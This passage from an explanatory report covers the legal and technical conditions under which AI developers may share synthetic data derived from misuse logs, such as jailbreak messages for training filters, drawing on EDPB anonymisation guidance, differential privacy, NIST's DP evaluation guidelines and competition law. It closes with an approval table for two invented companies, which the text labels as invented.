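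A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" chance that someone could get personal data about the people in its training set, from its parameters or by querying it. The regulator has to consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and the chance must be insignificant for every person in the data. An average attack score like those published for privGAN can't show this, because a model that exposes even one person isn't anonymous.

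The EDPB tells regulators to look at how many attack tests a developer ran, how good they were and which attacks they covered. But it warns that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It also accepts that a model open only to employees may need less testing than a public one.

The opinion gives differential privacy (DP) as an example of a training technique that can greatly reduce the risk of identification. Regulators should check that the technique was appropriate and effective, so a developer's claim to have used DP is not enough. The opinion sets no maximum epsilon, and no single item on its list of evidence is conclusive. A developer that has a proof of its DP guarantee still has to show that it built the system as designed, for example with code review reports.

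The developer's documentation should ideally describe the likely attackers, explain why the model should in theory resist them, and record who tested it, when, how and with what results. If regulators cannot confirm from this that the anonymisation was effective, they may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data from the model.

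### The 2026 draft on anonymisation

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) extend the analysis to datasets and mention synthetic data specifically. They are a draft that updates an opinion from 2014, and the public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Data are anonymous if they meet three criteria:

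- **No Record Isolation.** The data contain no unique combination of values that relates to a single person.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can match the data to other information about the same person.
- **No Inference.** Nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion about a particular person that could affect that person's rights or interests and that general knowledge would not support.

Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, but the owner has to analyse them further.

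The third criterion is the one the EDPB discusses for synthetic data. One way to check it is to generate the data twice, once from all the records and once without one person's, and see whether the conclusion about that person still follows. DP is defined by the same comparison, and a DP guarantee limits how much removing any one person's records can change the probability of any conclusion. An owner whose guarantee has a small epsilon can therefore answer the EDPB's question without repeating the comparison for each person in the log.

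The differential-privacy guarantee has to cover the same unit that the regulator uses, though. The EDPB uses "record" to mean everything in the data that is known to relate to one person, even if it fills many rows. A guarantee for each account comes much closer to covering a record in this sense than a guarantee for each conversation, which is too narrow.

The owner also has to argue that its epsilon makes identification unlikely enough. With an epsilon of 1, a rival that starts out 50% sure that a customer is in the log can become at most 73% sure, and one that starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7%. Whether either figure is "insignificant" is a legal judgement.

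Like DP, the EDPB distinguishes learning a general pattern from learning about a person in the data. In one of its examples, a bank finds from its anonymised loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and uses this to assess a new applicant. The conclusion about the applicant is personal data, but the loan records can remain anonymous because the applicant was never in them.

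In another example, someone estimates the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation but gets only one right, and cannot tell which one. The EDPB does not count this as a successful attack. It does count an attack that reliably exposes one person, even if the attack fails on everyone else. This matters for how testers report attacks, because average accuracy does not distinguish the two cases. The measure that Aerni and colleagues use, the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate, comes closer to doing so.

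### Anonymous for whom?

The same file can be anonymous for one company and personal data for another. The EDPB takes this from *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. When AI developers exchange data, the recipient's position matters most, including what it already knows about the same users. The EDPB advises against relying on a rival's lack of motivation to re-identify people. A rival's lack of skills doesn't help either if it could easily hire someone who has them.

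Regulators give less weight to a contractual ban on identifying people than to a statutory one. They generally assume that people obey the law, so a statutory ban can make an attack unlikely enough to ignore. The EDPB accepts a contractual ban only as a supplement to technical measures. In the table of attackers and secrets, "contract only" is therefore a weak answer for anything that concerns users, although a developer may accept it for its own secrets.

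The sender still has duties even if the file is anonymous for the recipient. In *EDPS v SRB*, the court held that the duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depends on whether the data were personal for the organisation that collected them. Making the synthetic file also involves processing real personal data, so the sender needs a legal basis and must explain the processing honestly to users. Processing conversations about health or politics requires a further exemption.

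An anonymous synthetic file may later become personal data if part of the real log leaks or someone publishes a better attack, so the EDPB recommends periodic checks. It expects AI agents to make re-identification easier.

The EU's definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower one as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Member states announced their negotiating position on the package in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In October 2026 the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position. An exchange that would be lawful only under the Commission's proposed definition should wait until that definition becomes law.

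The UK's Information Commissioner's Office uses a "motivated intruder" test in its 2025 guidance on anonymisation. The intruder is a competent person with access to public sources but no specialist skills or inside knowledge. A rival AI developer has both the skills and the knowledge, so this test would be too easy to pass when developers share synthetic data.

### What NIST asks about a DP claim

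A software vendor might promise that its DP product makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. NIST uses this example to explain why it published guidelines on such claims. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, arrange the relevant factors in a pyramid, because a good epsilon is worth little if the foundations are weak. They also describe "privacy hazards", the common ways in which a sound theory goes wrong in practice. For a synthetic-data exchange, the main questions are these:

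1. How large is epsilon, and does it include every release of data about the same people?
2. Does the guarantee protect one event or everything from one user?
3. Who handles the real data before the noise goes in, and does everyone affected have reason to trust them?
4. Does the software do what the proof assumes, and who can reach the real data by another route?

Besides the coding errors in PATE-GAN, the fourth question covers flaws in how the noise is generated. Computers store ordinary decimal numbers with limited precision, so a simple noise generator can produce only certain values. The true count then slightly affects which noisy totals are possible. If a total is possible only with a client's record included, an attacker who sees it knows that the client is in the data, whatever the stated epsilon. Well-designed DP libraries avoid this by generating or rounding the noise differently,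 which is a good reason to use one instead of writing one's own code.

The NIST guidelines help a reader question a claim, but following them does not certify a product. A vendor that calls its product "NIST-compliant" still has to answer each of the approver's questions.

### Why competition law applies to artificial records

Competition law restricts exchanges between rivals because companies that know one another's plans have less reason to compete. Sharing synthetic data can raise the same concern. If a synthetic misuse log accurately shows that 30% of flagged accounts belong to business customers, mostly in two countries, the recipient learns about the sender's market. Synthetic transcripts from tests of an unannounced product reveal that the product exists. Differential privacy for each account or test does not hide either fact.

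In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) issued guidelines in 2000 on collaboration among competitors, including information sharing (Morgan Lewis, *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*, 2024). The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. In a request for public comments, the FTC and DOJ (2026) acknowledged that this had left industry without guidance. They asked about information and data sharing, among other topics, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment*. The agencies were still working on replacements in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the new guidelines should address.

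The withdrawal did not make exchanges illegal. Unless an exchange is part of something like price-fixing, US courts normally weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. But a company can no longer show that it stayed within official guidelines. It can ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, exchanging commercially sensitive information can infringe EU competition law even if the companies agree on nothing else. One company's disclosure to another can be enough, which puts the recipient at risk too. Older and more aggregated data cause less concern, but aggregation does little when there are only two companies. An exchange that restricts competition can still be lawful if its benefits outweigh the harm, customers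 get a fair share of those benefits, and no less restrictive exchange would achieve them.

That last condition is useful when designing an exchange. If a filter needs only the text of jailbreaks, the sender should leave out customer types, countries and volumes. The recipient can restrict the file to safety staff who have no part in pricing or product decisions.

### Is there an exception for safety?

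Neither the United States nor the EU has a general antitrust exemption for AI safety. The recent American debate has mostly been about letting companies slow development together, which is more ambitious than sharing data. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to do this, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline gives the administration's view that the companies wanted protection from competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had earlier questioned the companies' sincerity, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported in September 2026.

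An exchange of synthetic jailbreaks is much easier to defend under competition law than an agreement to delay products, because it need not limit what either company sells. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection. Others want clearer rules first. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* was still asking its contributors whether existing law was adequate for safety agreements or whether they needed special protection.

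A narrower US exemption, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, may help. It protects companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats, so it would cover at most the part of a misuse log that concerns cyberattacks. The law lapsed in October 2025 and Congress revived it only temporarily, so lawyers need to check that it is in force on the day of the exchange.

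### Reporting an incident to the authorities

Some developers have a separate duty to report serious safety incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes two laws that impose it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

These reports go to public authorities. The laws do not require a developer to send anything to a rival, so a developer cannot use them as a defence if an exchange breaks competition or data-protection law. A synthetic record cannot replace a report, because the authority needs to know what actually happened.

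### An approval file

The approver can put the evidence for an exchange on one page. The example below uses two invented AI developers, Alder and Birch, and all its figures are invented too.

| Item | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Exchange | Alder sends Birch a file of 50,000 synthetic user messages to train filters against jailbreaks. Alder keeps the generator. |
| Source | Alder's misuse log for January to June 2026, with 60,000 accounts. A cap of ten conversations per account removed 35% of conversations. The model's answers are left out. |
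| Users' secrets | Whether an account is in the log, and everything it did. Attackers: Birch, which may know the same users; anyone who steals the file; people who plant records. |
| Alder's secrets | How many attacks its safeguards miss, its share of business customers, and its users' countries. Attacker: Birch. |
| Unit | One account. A person with two accounts has twice the epsilon. |
| Epsilon and delta | This file: 1 and 0.000001. Table of harm categories already published: 0.5 and 0. Reserved for an update of that table: 0.5 and 0. Total: 2 and 0.000001. |
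| What the total allows | An attacker can detect at most 0.74% of accounts at one false alarm in 1,000, or be right at most 88% of the time with even odds. |
| Proof | DP fine-tuning of a public model that never saw the log, with settings chosen on public chats. An outside reviewer checked the analysis and the code. |
| Audit | Alder sent Birch a hash of the plan first. With 1,000 canary accounts, half of them in the training data, the lower bound on epsilon was 0.3. With the noise switched off, it was 2.9. |
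| Attack tests: company-level facts | Testers estimated the miss rate and the share of business customers no better with the file than without it. They estimated the mix of languages to within two points, so Alder kept only English messages and repeated the test, which found no leak. |
| Other checks outside the bound | Reviewers deleted every message that named a private person, because many accounts may mention the same one. They found no brand names planted by groups of accounts. |
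| Missing content | Probably most techniques that fewer than 14 accounts used. A specialist wrote six examples by hand, which need separate approval. |
| Legal review | Data protection: anonymous for Birch; Alder's privacy notice covers making the file. Competition: no prices, customer names or product plans. |
| Contract | Use only for safety filters, by 11 named safety staff. No attempts to identify users or estimate Alder's business figures. No re-release of the file or of a generator trained on it. Deletion after 12 months; notice of any leak within 24 hours. |
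| Decision | Approve. Review after six months, after any leak or relevant new attack, and before any further release from this log. |

Small changes to the entries could reverse the decision. If the epsilon of 1 protected each conversation instead of each account, an account with ten conversations would have almost no guarantee. If the audit had also given 0.3 with the noise switched off, it could not have detected missing noise, and Alder would have to design a stronger audit before sending anything.
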